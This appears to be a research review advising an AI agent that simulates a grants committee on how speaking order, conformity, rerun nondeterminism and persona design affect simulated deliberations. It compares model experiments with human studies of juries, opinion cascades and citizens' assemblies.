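| Model | Gave the same verdict in the previous round | One earlier speaker gave it in this round | One speaker gave it in an earlier round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 times | 8.68 times | 1.29 times |
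| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 times | 1.05 times | 1.47 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 times | 5.21 times | 1.01 times |

Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two verdicts. By these estimates, when the speaker just before it chooses one, its chance of choosing the same one rises from 50% to about 90% for GPT, 84% for Gemini and 51% for Claude.

GPT was both the most stubborn model and the most conformist. It tended to stick to a verdict once it had given one, but if it heard another verdict first, it usually began by agreeing with it. This suggests that the agent could weaken the effect of order by having every simulated member write down a view before the discussion. It should do so only if the real committee does something similar, such as circulating comments before a meeting. Otherwise the simulation would be less sensitive to order than the committee is.

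The order of the second and third speakers also mattered. In three-model deliberations, GPT steered more than 70% of dilemmas towards "not in the wrong" when it spoke first and Claude spoke third, but the effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A test that only rotates the first speaker could miss this, because GPT speaks first in both orders.

Instructions about reaching agreement also changed the results. The default prompt told the models not to change a verdict just to reach consensus. When the researchers encouraged more compromise in the simultaneous format, GPT revised its verdict about five times as often with Claude and 18 times as often with Gemini. The share of dilemmas that ended in consensus rose less, from 90.6% to 93.8% with Claude and from 82.6% to 92.7% with Gemini. Some pairs swapped positions because each model adopted the other's view at the same time.

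A grants committee played by GPT-4.1 would probably seem much more sensitive to order than the same committee played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The agent therefore can't reuse a figure from this experiment, and should repeat its test whenever it switches models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so their averages over 1,000 dilemmas are more reliable than the result for any single dilemma.

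### Last on a list, first in a discussion

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that initially seems to contradict the advantage of speaking first. Ten copies of a model each answer a question independently. Every copy then receives the list of answers with their reasoning and gives an updated answer. The researchers changed only the order of the list.

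Later answers carried more weight. Moving the correct answers from their usual fixed positions to the end of the list raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 41% to 64%. On questions about geometric shapes, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output went from 65% to 90%. Some stronger models gained little. GPT-4o-mini improved by about three points on the logic puzzles and four on the shapes, and a larger Qwen model that already scored 94% on the logic puzzles didn't improve on them.

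In another test, the researchers started with 40 answers on one side of a question and added answers from the other side to the end of the list. Twenty were enough to reverse the result about half the time, even though the original answers still outnumbered them two to one. The later answers could reverse the result whether they were correct or incorrect.

The two findings are compatible because the lists contained answers that already existed, so moving an answer to the end changed where the models read it but not what the other answers said. In a live discussion, the first speaker affects what everyone else says. The last speaker's message may be the most recent in the transcript, but it may also repeat the first speaker's view, as in the debate about the shaft. Both effects can occur in a live discussion, and in the experiment by Xu and colleagues the first speaker's advantage was stronger.

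This matters for the test described earlier that uses less compute, in which the agent collects one opening statement from each member, shuffles the statements and has everyone vote. The treasurer's statement may sway the votes most when it comes last, even though in a live discussion she may have the most influence when she speaks first. So shuffling the statements can show that the simulated members are sensitive to order, but the agent shouldn't use the results to predict which speaking order favours the theatre.

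### How fast discussions drift apart

Shimao and colleagues also measured how fast differences between runs grew over the 20 rounds of their committee discussions. In each round, every agent gave a number for how strongly it preferred each of three options. The researchers averaged these numbers over the committee and compared the averages from different runs.

For example, if one run's average preferences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and another's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The average distance over all pairs of runs in round t is D(t). The *divergence index*, written λ, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. In other words, it assumes that

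D(t) ≈ D(0) · e^(λt).

The runs drift apart if λ is positive, stay the same distance apart if it is zero, and come together if it is negative.

The researchers reported the index for a health policy scenario in which they sent identical requests repeatedly to commercial models with the randomness setting at zero. They compared committees built on one model with committees that mixed several, and tested agents with and without assigned roles. The roles were a chair and one member each for welfare, rights, equity and security.

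| Committee | Divergence index | Growth per round | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 2.2% | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 5.6% | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 9.9% | 5.0 times |
| Several models, with roles | 0.0519 | 5.3% | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles made the runs diverge faster when one model played every member, but more slowly when the committee mixed models, so more variety among the members doesn't always make the result less stable. The grants simulation is most like the second row, because its members have distinct personas but may share one model.

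In the health scenario, removing the chair's instructions lowered the index more than removing any other member's. The estimated effect was in the same direction in all five scenarios where the researchers tried this, although the evidence was strong in only two. The chair's job was to draw the discussion together, so the effect may arise because a summary repeats whichever argument happened to come up early, and everyone then responds to it again.

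Runs diverged less when the agents had a shorter memory. Cutting it to a single argument also lowered the index in the two scenarios where researchers tried it. The developer of a grants agent could easily make simulated decisions look steadier by shortening the agents' memory. But real committee members remember more than the last thing someone said, so this could hide sensitivity that the real group has.

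The index is a limited measure of path sensitivity because it describes how fast the runs separate, not how far apart they are or whether they end in different decisions. Runs that start far apart and stay equally far apart have an index of zero, while a tiny difference can grow quickly without ever affecting the vote. The length of the discussion also matters. At the rate in the second row, the distance would grow by only about 11% between the first and third rounds. Small differences may therefore have less time to grow in the theatre discussion, though they could still matter if the vote is close.

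When Shimao and colleagues reworded the scenarios in their setup without randomness, the discussions still diverged in nearly all of them. In the health scenario, they diverged whether the changes were to the phrasing or only to the formatting. An agent with a fully repeatable setup can't measure rerun noise by repeating the same input, but it can run each speaking order with several harmless layout changes. If the outcomes vary as much within an order as between orders, there is no good evidence that the order matters.

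### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Above zero, the software can pick less likely tokens, so reruns differ. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, and many users expect identical requests to give identical replies.

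Running a language model twice on the same input often produces different text, because computers round numbers. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions, and changing their order can very slightly change the probabilities it assigns to tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that such a difference can swap the two most probable tokens when they are almost tied.

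The order of the additions can change because companies process many users' requests together, in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. They argued that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but a user's request may be in a different batch each time. The reply can then depend on how many other people are using the service.

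Sending requests one at a time doesn't always prevent identical requests from getting different answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) did this and still studied differences that arose when the software reused stored calculations from an earlier request. Software often reuses calculations when two requests begin with the same text, as they do in simulated deliberations, where each request repeats the transcript so far and adds one more turn.

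*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations across several models and types of hardware. They were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, and significant for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. This fits the idea that a model's output is easiest to change at points where another continuation was also likely.

Even rare changes add up over a long discussion. If the theatre discussion were 3,000 tokens long and rounding changed one token choice in 10,000, about 26% of reruns would contain at least one changed token, and everything after it could be different.

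This noise is hard to measure because it depends on conditions that the agent can't see. If the agent ran all the discussions with the treasurer first in the morning and all those with the secretary first at night, a change in the company's servers could look like an effect of order. The agent should therefore mix the orders throughout. A batch of quick reruns at temperature zero may also understate the noise if conditions stay the same during the batch. It is usually simpler to run the model at its normal temperature and repeat each order.

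Rerunning a simulation doesn't always change its overall success rate much. *CyberJurors* (2026), which simulated juries that settle disputes between online buyers and sellers, ran the same 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs (P = 0.91). However, it used Cochran's Q test, which checks whether the overall share of successes changes from run to run. If ten verdicts changed from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, the share would stay the same and the test would find no difference. The result therefore doesn't show whether the decision in a particular case is stable, which is what matters for the grants agent.

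### From a near-tie to a different decision

When Shimao and Khern-am-nuai nudged the model's internal state at such near-ties, as described earlier, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%). The strongest nudges were as large as the internal state itself, far larger than any change rounding would cause. Without the two largest sizes, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials (3.7%), and it still never changed where the top token was well ahead. These percentages describe how the model reacts to deliberate interference, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary reruns differ.

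The researchers also tested whether the closeness of the two tokens was the cause. At the same places in the text, they pushed the model's state in a direction that either narrowed or widened the gap between the top two tokens. Narrowing the gap changed the text in 43.3% of trials, and widening it changed the text in 2.5%.

The effect extended beyond punctuation. Among tokens made of letters or digits, the text changed in 10.8% of trials at near-ties and in none of the others. In five further policy scenarios, the figures were 14.9% and 0.2%. A smaller version of the model gave a similar result.

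Most changes in the text didn't affect the outcome. Of the 15 changed discussions that the researchers followed to the end, 11 differed only in their wording. Three others ended in a different decision, and in the last one the agents' stated preferences changed but the decision didn't. A changed token may be filler that nobody responds to, or it may alter a claim that the next speaker builds on.

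The same could happen in the theatre discussion. If the treasurer calls the theatre's budget "small" instead of "modest", the others will probably carry on as before. But if a near-tie between tokens leads her to mention the budget instead of the merger, the secretary may respond with her own doubts about the budget, and the committee may never discuss the clubs' ten years of work. Both changes can start with a single token, and the agent can't tell from the probabilities which one matters, so it has to let the discussion run to the vote.

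## Experiments on how much order and early opinions matter in human groups

If the simulated grants committee changes its decision with the speaking order, it may be copying something real committees do, or exaggerating it. To tell which, we need to know how much order matters among people. That is hard to measure, because five people can't discuss the youth theatre, forget the discussion and start again with someone else speaking first. Researchers instead give the same question to many similar groups. In some experiments the members argue, and in others they only see each other's choices, which is where early opinions seem to matter most.

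### The same question in separate worlds

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts published an experiment called Music Lab, in which visitors to a music website chose unfamiliar songs to download. The researchers split the visitors into separate "worlds", where people could see what earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded. Some hits in one world were among the least popular songs in another.

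Such worlds are a rough human counterpart to rerunning a simulation, because the question stays the same while the early choices differ by chance. But each world contains different people, whereas the grants agent reruns the same five personas.

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, by Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), applied this design to political opinions. They recruited 4,581 Democrats and Republicans in the United States for two experiments with ten worlds each. The 20 statements were about issues on which few people had settled views, such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds, the colour of each statement showed which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with it. In the other two, people answered without this information.

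In the first experiment, people sided with the earlier members of their party 62% of the time when they could see the colour, compared with 51% when they couldn't. This fairly modest pull on individuals had a large effect on the worlds. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. Democrats favoured a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it in two worlds, and the parties took the opposite sides in two others. Across all pairs of worlds with visible opinions, the party more likely to agree changed in 49% of comparisons, about as often as if each world had tossed a coin. (The count of 13 probably includes only clear reversals, because 13 statements couldn't produce a rate of 49% by themselves.)

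Some of this variation comes from chance differences between the participants in each world. Macy and colleagues measured the gap between the parties as the share of Democrats who agreed minus the share of Republicans who agreed. This gap differed by an average of 0.28 between two worlds with visible opinions. With about 115 members of each party per world, chance differences between participants would produce an average difference of about 0.07. Most of the rest must come from people following each other.

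The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the worlds without visible opinions was a weaker predictor, whether its correlation was 0.18 or 0.43. Macy and colleagues give both figures in different places, and 0.18 is roughly the square of 0.43.

### When people think about reasons first

In their second experiment, Macy and colleagues turned the survey into a game. Before giving an opinion, people picked an explanation for their party's position and predicted which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100. The researchers expected the game to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but the influence weakened. About 38% of predictions went against the trend people had just seen. The correlation with the first ten answers fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the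 worlds without visible opinions was 0.69.

The researchers think the extra tasks probably drew attention to the statement itself and away from what others had said. This is encouraging for committees, which are supposed to discuss reasons. But the researchers proposed this account after seeing the results, and choosing one of three ready-made explanations is very different from having a discussion. Parties still swapped sides between worlds in this version.

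How people learn about earlier opinions also affects whether early accidents last. A later reanalysis of Music Lab by van de Rijt found that its social-influence worlds were gradually becoming more like the worlds without influence. Every download of an unpopular song moved it up the charts a little, so later downloads could correct an early accident. Macy and colleagues showed participants only which party was ahead, not by how much. A few dissenters therefore usually didn't change the display, and the researchers found no sign that the worlds were converging. They chose this display partly because it made early accidents harder to reverse.

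The grants agent's software involves a similar choice. The last member learns more from a running tally of "three for, one against" than from a chair's remark that the committee seems to favour the theatre. If the real chair makes such remarks and never gives numbers, the simulated chair should do the same.

### Votes that others can hear

Juries are closer to a grants committee, because a small group discusses one case and has to decide it. AOM Insights' *The Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions* mentions a study in which two-thirds of juries took an unofficial vote within the first 30 minutes. If jurors announce these votes one at a time, the first few could sway the rest before anyone has argued about the evidence.

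*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared juries that voted simultaneously with juries that voted in sequence, under both majority and unanimity rules. People voted significantly differently in the two formats, and those who voted in sequence used the earlier votes as information about the case.

The same experiments tested a subtler kind of reasoning. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other votes leave it undecided, so in a simultaneous vote a very careful juror could ask what the others must have seen for that to happen. People didn't seem to reason this way reliably, but they may respond when they can tell that their vote is decisive. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, found that people who can tip their group into a decision tend to vote so that the group doesn't end without one, as a hung jury does.

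Suppose the grants committee needs four of its five votes to fund or refuse anything, and the first four members have voted three to one for the theatre. The last member has doubts, but if she votes against it, the committee will reach no decision. She might vote for the theatre to avoid that, even if she would have voted against it had she gone second. Order can affect her vote this way without anyone persuading her, and written ballots would largely remove the effect. The agent should therefore copy the committee's voting procedure, including whether members vote aloud.

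### Why a changed vote may not change the verdict

In the late 1980s, James Davis and colleagues studied the sequence and timing of votes in mock-jury straw polls. Effects on verdicts are much harder to detect than effects on individual votes, because each jury provides only one verdict. In an earlier experiment on other questions, Davis, Holt and colleagues (1981) put 618 students into 103 six-person juries (*Effects of Consensus Requirements and Multiple Decisions on Mock Juror Verdict Preferences*). If half of those juries had voted in one order and half in another, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in verdicts only if it was about 27 percentage points or more. A mock-jury experiment that finds no significant effect of order on verdicts may therefore have missed a sizeable one.

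Verdicts may also change less than votes, because most juries start with a majority and that majority usually wins. *A Jury of One* notes that only a minority of trials end in acquittal after most jurors first favoured conviction.

A simple calculation shows how much the starting majority can matter. Suppose the first speaker opposes the majority, and each member of the majority has an independent 20% chance of switching to the speaker's side. Nobody switches the other way, and the group decides by simple majority.

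| Starting views | Switches needed to reverse the decision | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2, committee of five | 1 of 3 | 49% |
| 4 to 1, committee of five | 2 of 4 | 18% |
| 7 to 5, jury of twelve | 2 of 7 | 42% |
| 10 to 2, jury of twelve | 5 of 10 | 3% |

The first speaker has the same influence on each listener in all four rows. Even so, an experiment with lopsided juries would show that order hardly affects verdicts, while one with divided juries would show a large effect. Macy and colleagues chose statements on which the parties barely differed initially, so their worlds were more like the divided groups.

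The calculation leaves out cascades, in which each person who switches makes the next person more likely to switch. Cascades make reversals more common than in the table, especially where the decision requires several switches. Discussion can also weaken a cascade, because a member of the majority may answer the first speaker with a good argument.

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer asked whether groups are more or less biased than individuals, and found no clear pattern in earlier experiments. They then used a model by Davis that predicts a group's decision from its members' initial views. In that model, whether a group is more or less biased than individuals depends most on how it turns its members' views into a decision. It also depends on the size of the group, the members' initial judgments, and the type and strength of the bias.

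For example, suppose a certain wording makes each member of a five-person committee 10 percentage points more likely to favour refusal, and the majority decides without further discussion. If each member's chance of favouring refusal rises from 50% to 60%, the committee's chance of refusing rises from 50% to 68%. If each member's chance rises from 80% to 90%, the committee's rises from 94% to 99%. Majority voting therefore nearly doubles the effect of the wording in the first case and halves it in the second. The grants agent thus learns little from a measure of how easily individuals follow others unless it also knows how the committee is divided.

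The direction of the majority can matter as well as its size. According to *A Jury of One*, experiments with mock juries suggest that jurors who favour acquittal persuade the others more easily than jurors who favour conviction. A grants committee may also be easier to persuade in one direction, perhaps towards refusal because the written rules seem to require it. If so, a treasurer who opens with her objections could change the decision more often than a supporter of the theatre who opens with its merits.

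### What people expect a first speaker to do

Public votes can also change while private views stay the same. In *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, Richardson, Davis and Keil asked people to predict the votes of an imaginary five-member team choosing between two model aeroplane designs. Four members privately preferred the blue design and one preferred the yellow. The members announced their votes one by one, starting with the one who preferred yellow.

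When the description called the first speaker "very popular", 88 of 118 people expected at least one of the other four to vote for yellow, and 52 expected all four to. Without that description, 46 of 120 expected at least one to vote for yellow, and 19 expected all four to. In both versions, about three-quarters of people thought all four would still privately prefer blue. They expected the team's final choice, made after a discussion, to follow the public votes.

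The prediction changed when the dissenter spoke last. About nine in ten people then expected the team to choose blue, whether or not the dissenter was popular. People also saw the second speaker as pivotal. Those who thought the second speaker would follow the first usually expected everyone else to follow too.

In another version, people saw all five members vote for yellow and learned nothing about their private views. They trusted this unanimous vote less when the first speaker was popular.

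Richardson and colleagues measured people's expectations, not the votes of real teams, so their figures don't show how often a popular first speaker actually changes a decision. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so simulations may reproduce what people expect to happen in a meeting, which could be more dramatic than what does happen. The agent can at least check for the pattern the participants described by asking each persona for a private vote alongside its public one. If the two keep diverging when the chair speaks first, the agent should find out whether the real committee votes by ballot before trusting the public result.

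### Three juries on wind farms

The participants in the experiments with separate worlds did not talk to each other. *Deliberative Distortions* sets a much higher standard for deliberation, in which participants exchange a wide range of relevant arguments, respond to one another, and reconsider their own views with an open mind. Only a few studies have had several groups deliberate in roughly this way on the same question.

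Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, compared three citizens' juries in Scotland. Each had 14 to 18 members, who spent two Saturdays working out principles for deciding about wind farms. The juries had the same task, programme and facilitators, but two of the five witnesses were different for the Coldstream jury. Jurors filled in questionnaires at four points. The table gives their average opinion of wind power and energy policy, on a scale from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive).

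| Jury | Start | After the witnesses | Two or three weeks later | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream, no wind farm nearby | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh, wind farm proposed | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy, large wind farm nearby | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The gap between the most positive and the most negative jury grew from 3.9 points to 10.5. It also grew on the other two scales, which covered local wind farms and how developers plan them. Someone who convened only the Helensburgh jury would have drawn quite different conclusions about what Scots think after deliberating than someone who convened only the Aberfeldy jury.

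Still, this isn't a clean measure of path sensitivity, because the researchers couldn't assign people to towns at random and the towns had different experience of wind farms. The Helensburgh jury also started out less balanced, because the people who had signed up but didn't attend were mostly moderate supporters of wind energy. The one juror who stayed in favour throughout said they felt like "the only one". Several jurors said the group's discussions had backed up their own opinions. Even so, some members of that jury became more supportive while others became more opposed.

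Most of the separation had appeared by the end of the first day, when jurors had heard the witnesses but hadn't begun their formal deliberation. They had already talked over lunch and in small groups that prepared questions, so the timing doesn't rule out an effect of discussion. Thompson and colleagues thought jurors also paid more attention to the evidence because they expected to have to defend their views later.

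Who attends the grants committee's meeting may well matter more than who speaks first. If the theatre's two likeliest supporters are absent, their support will be missing in every speaking order. The agent should therefore measure the effect of absences separately from path sensitivity. It could simulate the full committee in different speaking orders, then repeat the test with likely absences if the minutes show that members often miss meetings.

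### Many small rooms with one agenda

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of groups. In a 2021 online event, 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in small video rooms. The organisers assigned people to rooms at random, and an automated moderator gave speakers up to 45 seconds each. Sixty rooms discussed one agenda and 56 discussed another, which makes this one of the closest human equivalents to rerunning a discussion.

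The researchers used a language model to rate how far each of 6,232 statements supported or opposed the proposal under discussion, from 0 for opposition to 2 for support. They compared each room's average rating with the change in its members' opinions, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. In rooms where the average rating was one point higher, opinion shifted 1.6 points further towards the proposal, after adjusting for the room's initial opinion and the topic. Among people who said nothing about that proposal, the corresponding figure was 1.2 points.

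The views people voiced in a room were linked to where the room ended up, even for those who only listened. The link was stronger when speakers supported their points with examples or anecdotes. New ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues caution that they can't show the statements caused the shift. People may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the room. They also didn't test speaking order, so a room could have moved towards a proposal because a supporter spoke first or because supporters spoke more often.

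Their data from two other events, in 2022 and 2023, help show how much people's answers vary without any discussion. At each event, a control group answered the same survey twice and took no other part. For each question, the researchers measured how closely people kept the same rank order, from most opposed to most in favour, between the two surveys. In the 2022 control group, the typical rank correlation was 0.296, which means that two people picked at random kept their relative order about 65% of the time. Among those who deliberated, it was 0.248, or about 62%. In 2023, the percentages were 69% for the control group and 66% for those who deliberated.

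On nearly every question, people's opinions changed more after deliberation than when they simply answered twice, but the difference was small compared with the change that happened without deliberation. Human groups evidently have something like rerun noise. If the agent asked the five committee members about the theatre in March and again in April, some might answer differently without having talked to anyone. A simulation is probably too steady if every persona gives the same private answer in every run.

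### How much variation to expect from the theatre committee

The two-year rule has never been applied to a merger, so the members may have no settled views about doing so. In that respect the case resembles the statements that Macy and colleagues chose, where early answers had a lot of influence. But the members also have long-standing opinions about money, risk and local arts groups, and they have to give each other reasons. Both should give the first speaker less influence than the first ten people had in a world of coloured statements.

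Discussion doesn't always bring out the facts that would make a decision more stable. Stasser and Titus (1985) observed that members who each know only some of the facts could piece together all of them by talking, but often don't. If only the secretary knows how well the two drama clubs were run, the decision may depend on whether she mentions it before the others have made up their minds. A simulation won't reproduce this effect if it gives every persona the same information.

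Past meetings can also affect who gives way. In an exploratory study, *Longitudinal Patterns of Group Decisions*, Corfman, Steckel and Lehmann (1990) found that when members felt equally strongly, those who had lost earlier decisions tended to win later ones, apparently because members wanted to be fair. If the committee overruled the treasurer on the last two applications, the others may give way to her on this one, whoever speaks first. The agent's reruns all start from the same history, so they can include this effect only if the personas know about those votes.

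None of these experiments reran one small committee in several speaking orders, so they give no human percentage to compare with the 21-point difference that Xu and colleagues found between language models. They do suggest comparing the reruns with the personas' private votes, which the agent can collect before the discussion starts. If the private votes are five to nil for funding and the reruns still split evenly, the simulated members are giving way far more easily than the jury evidence suggests. If the private votes are three to two and the reruns split evenly, the real committee might well do the same.

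## Whether simulated deliberations match real ones, and how their flaws distort the spread

The spread of the agent's reruns is informative about the real committee only if the simulated members hold roughly the same views as the real ones and influence each other about as much. Several research groups tested whether simulations meet these conditions in 2026 and found that they often don't. Some failures make the spread too small, and others make it too large.

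### Members who are too alike

Jang and colleagues asked 640 Korean personas to choose between two policies on each of eight questions from two national surveys. Each persona had demographic details and a short life story. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the share choosing a given policy differed from the real survey result by 31 percentage points on average. For example, almost every persona preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of survey respondents. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points.

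The personas also varied too little within each demographic group. On three questions with eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people from the same group.

A grants committee with this flaw would start its discussions with too large a majority. Large majorities are hard to reverse, so nearly every rerun would end the same way, whoever spoke first.

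Adding life stories to the demographic details didn't bring the personas' answers any closer to the survey's. The treasurer's persona may do better because it contains her past votes and remarks, which are more relevant to a grant decision than a life story is.

*Can LLMs deliberate?* introduced DelibSim, a benchmark that compares groups of five AI agents with real citizens' assemblies on the same 12 topics. It includes 1,980 runs across 11 combinations of models and settings. It measures a group's diversity of perspectives as the average distance between its members' answers to a survey on the topic. Before discussion, the AI groups scored 6.5 and the human groups 18.8. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) adds that discussion lowered the human score to 17.6 and slightly raised the AI score, to between 6.8 and 6.9.

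These AI agents had no personas, so 6.5 mainly reflects how similar a model's answers are when it isn't prompted to play different people. Groups that mixed models from several companies started at about 9.5. In a pilot with 60 deliberations, the researchers grouped real assembly members by their survey answers and wrote a persona for each group. With these personas, diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level.

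So personas can also be too different. One possible reason is that each persona described what set its group apart, which can exaggerate a tendency. Similarly, if the treasurer's persona mentions only her worry about groups that fold, the simulated treasurer may raise it against every applicant.

Discussion also changed the pilot's personas differently from people. In the real assemblies, it increased agreement on the policies more than agreement on the considerations behind them. The personas came to agree more on the considerations, but not on the policies. A simulated grants committee could likewise discuss mergers thoughtfully and then vote exactly as it would have before the discussion.

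### Discussions in which nobody hears the others

Jang and colleagues also tested whether simulated members influence each other. In their debates, 35% to 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds, which looks like persuasion. They reran the discussions as *sealed monologues*, in which each agent sees only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same positions, on average, as in the debates.

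The table shows the results for GPT-6-sol. Each group had six agents, three on each side at the start. The last column compares the gap between where a group's debate and its monologue ended with the gap between where two runs of the same monologue ended. This estimates how much difference the other members made beyond rerun noise.

| Question | Agents on the first side after debate | After monologue | Difference beyond rerun noise |
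|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth first | 5.70 | 5.70 | −0.05 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.20 |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| Solar and wind or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Childcare services or better teaching | 5.55 | 5.80 | 0.25 |
| Tax benefits or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Easier loans or reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 | 0.30 |

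Averaged over all the groups, the difference is 0.32 agents per group. For the other models it ranges from 0.18 to 0.59.

The last column is more useful than the averages for measuring spread. If the other members pushed half the groups one way and half the other, the averages wouldn't change, but the outcomes would scatter more. On solar and recycling technology, the averages differ by only 0.05 agents, while individual groups differ by 0.45 more than noise explains. The largest figure, 1.20, is for the only question that divided the personas fairly evenly in the initial survey. If the theatre's application divides the grants committee, the members may influence each other more than the overall average suggests.

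On most questions, though, the model's own leaning seems to have decided the outcome. The researchers also started some groups with all six agents on one side and others with all six on the opposite side, and on six of the seven questions the two sets of groups ended with similar positions. With GPT-6-luna, groups that began unanimously in favour of better teaching all ended unanimously in favour of childcare services.

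Nobody in those groups held the winning view at the start, so the result can't be a compromise between the members. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also found that groups built on some model families end up outside the range of their initial opinions. The anchoring models described earlier can't produce this result, because every listener moves towards a view that someone already holds. In 2024, Taubenfeld and colleagues had already found that simulated partisans drifted towards the underlying model's own position, whatever personas they were given.

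A developer probably wouldn't notice any of this from the transcripts. Two AI judges rated the sealed monologues at least as highly as the debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. In DelibSim, AI discussions scored 2.94 for quality on a scale from 0 to 4, and human discussions scored 2.98.

### How much simulated members listen

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much simulated members influence each other. Some found that changes that look like persuasion often happen without any influence from other members. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions and looked at those on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without any information about the others, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer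 once the copies saw what the others had chosen. The share of answers that changed without any information about peers ranged from 12% to 74% across models. On one set of science questions, the order of the peers' answers had little effect.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six small models answered questions and then read the same wrong answer six times. When no speaker was named, they abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing the statements to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

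Jang and colleagues found that agents discounted arguments from ordinary participants even more. They showed each agent an argument against its position and varied only the argument's stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched when the argument was labelled as their own previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. So a simulated treasurer's argument may carry less weight because the transcript attributes it to her.

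Other evidence suggests that agents strongly influence each other. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents answered questions over twelve rounds. Of the groups that disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end if they debated, compared with about 36% if the agents only reflected on their own answers. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), a mathematical model fitted to 20 rounds of discussion estimated the agents' openness to others' opinions at above 80%. That kind of estimate needs a control run, because agents who would all drift toward the same opinion on their own can look very open to each other.

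Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, did include a control without discussion. They gave ten personas firm views for or against subsidies for electric cars and surveyed them over 20 rounds. In the control, every agent stayed on its own side in all five models tested, but with discussion only 60% of the agents played by Claude Opus 5 did. Those played by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash formed two separate camps with or without discussion.

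The controls differed, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the sealed monologues. Agents in a sealed monologue write three arguments and can persuade themselves, while Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' control agents wrote nothing and only answered the survey again. When Jang and colleagues also had agents answer again without writing, GPT-6-sol agents changed 16% of their answers, but the groups stayed close to an even split. Much of the movement in the monologues therefore seems to come from agents writing arguments and then reading them back.

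The type of question probably matters as well. Three colleagues agreeing on an exam answer is evidence that it's right, while a vote for the theatre isn't evidence of that kind. The results also vary widely between models, so the agent has to measure how much its own simulated members influence each other.

### Comparing simulations with real decisions

In 2017, South Korea convened a panel of citizens to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues simulated the panel with 498 agents in groups of six. They based each agent on a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

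| | At the start | After reading about the issue | After discussion | After sealed monologues | After discussion, with positions restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
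| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

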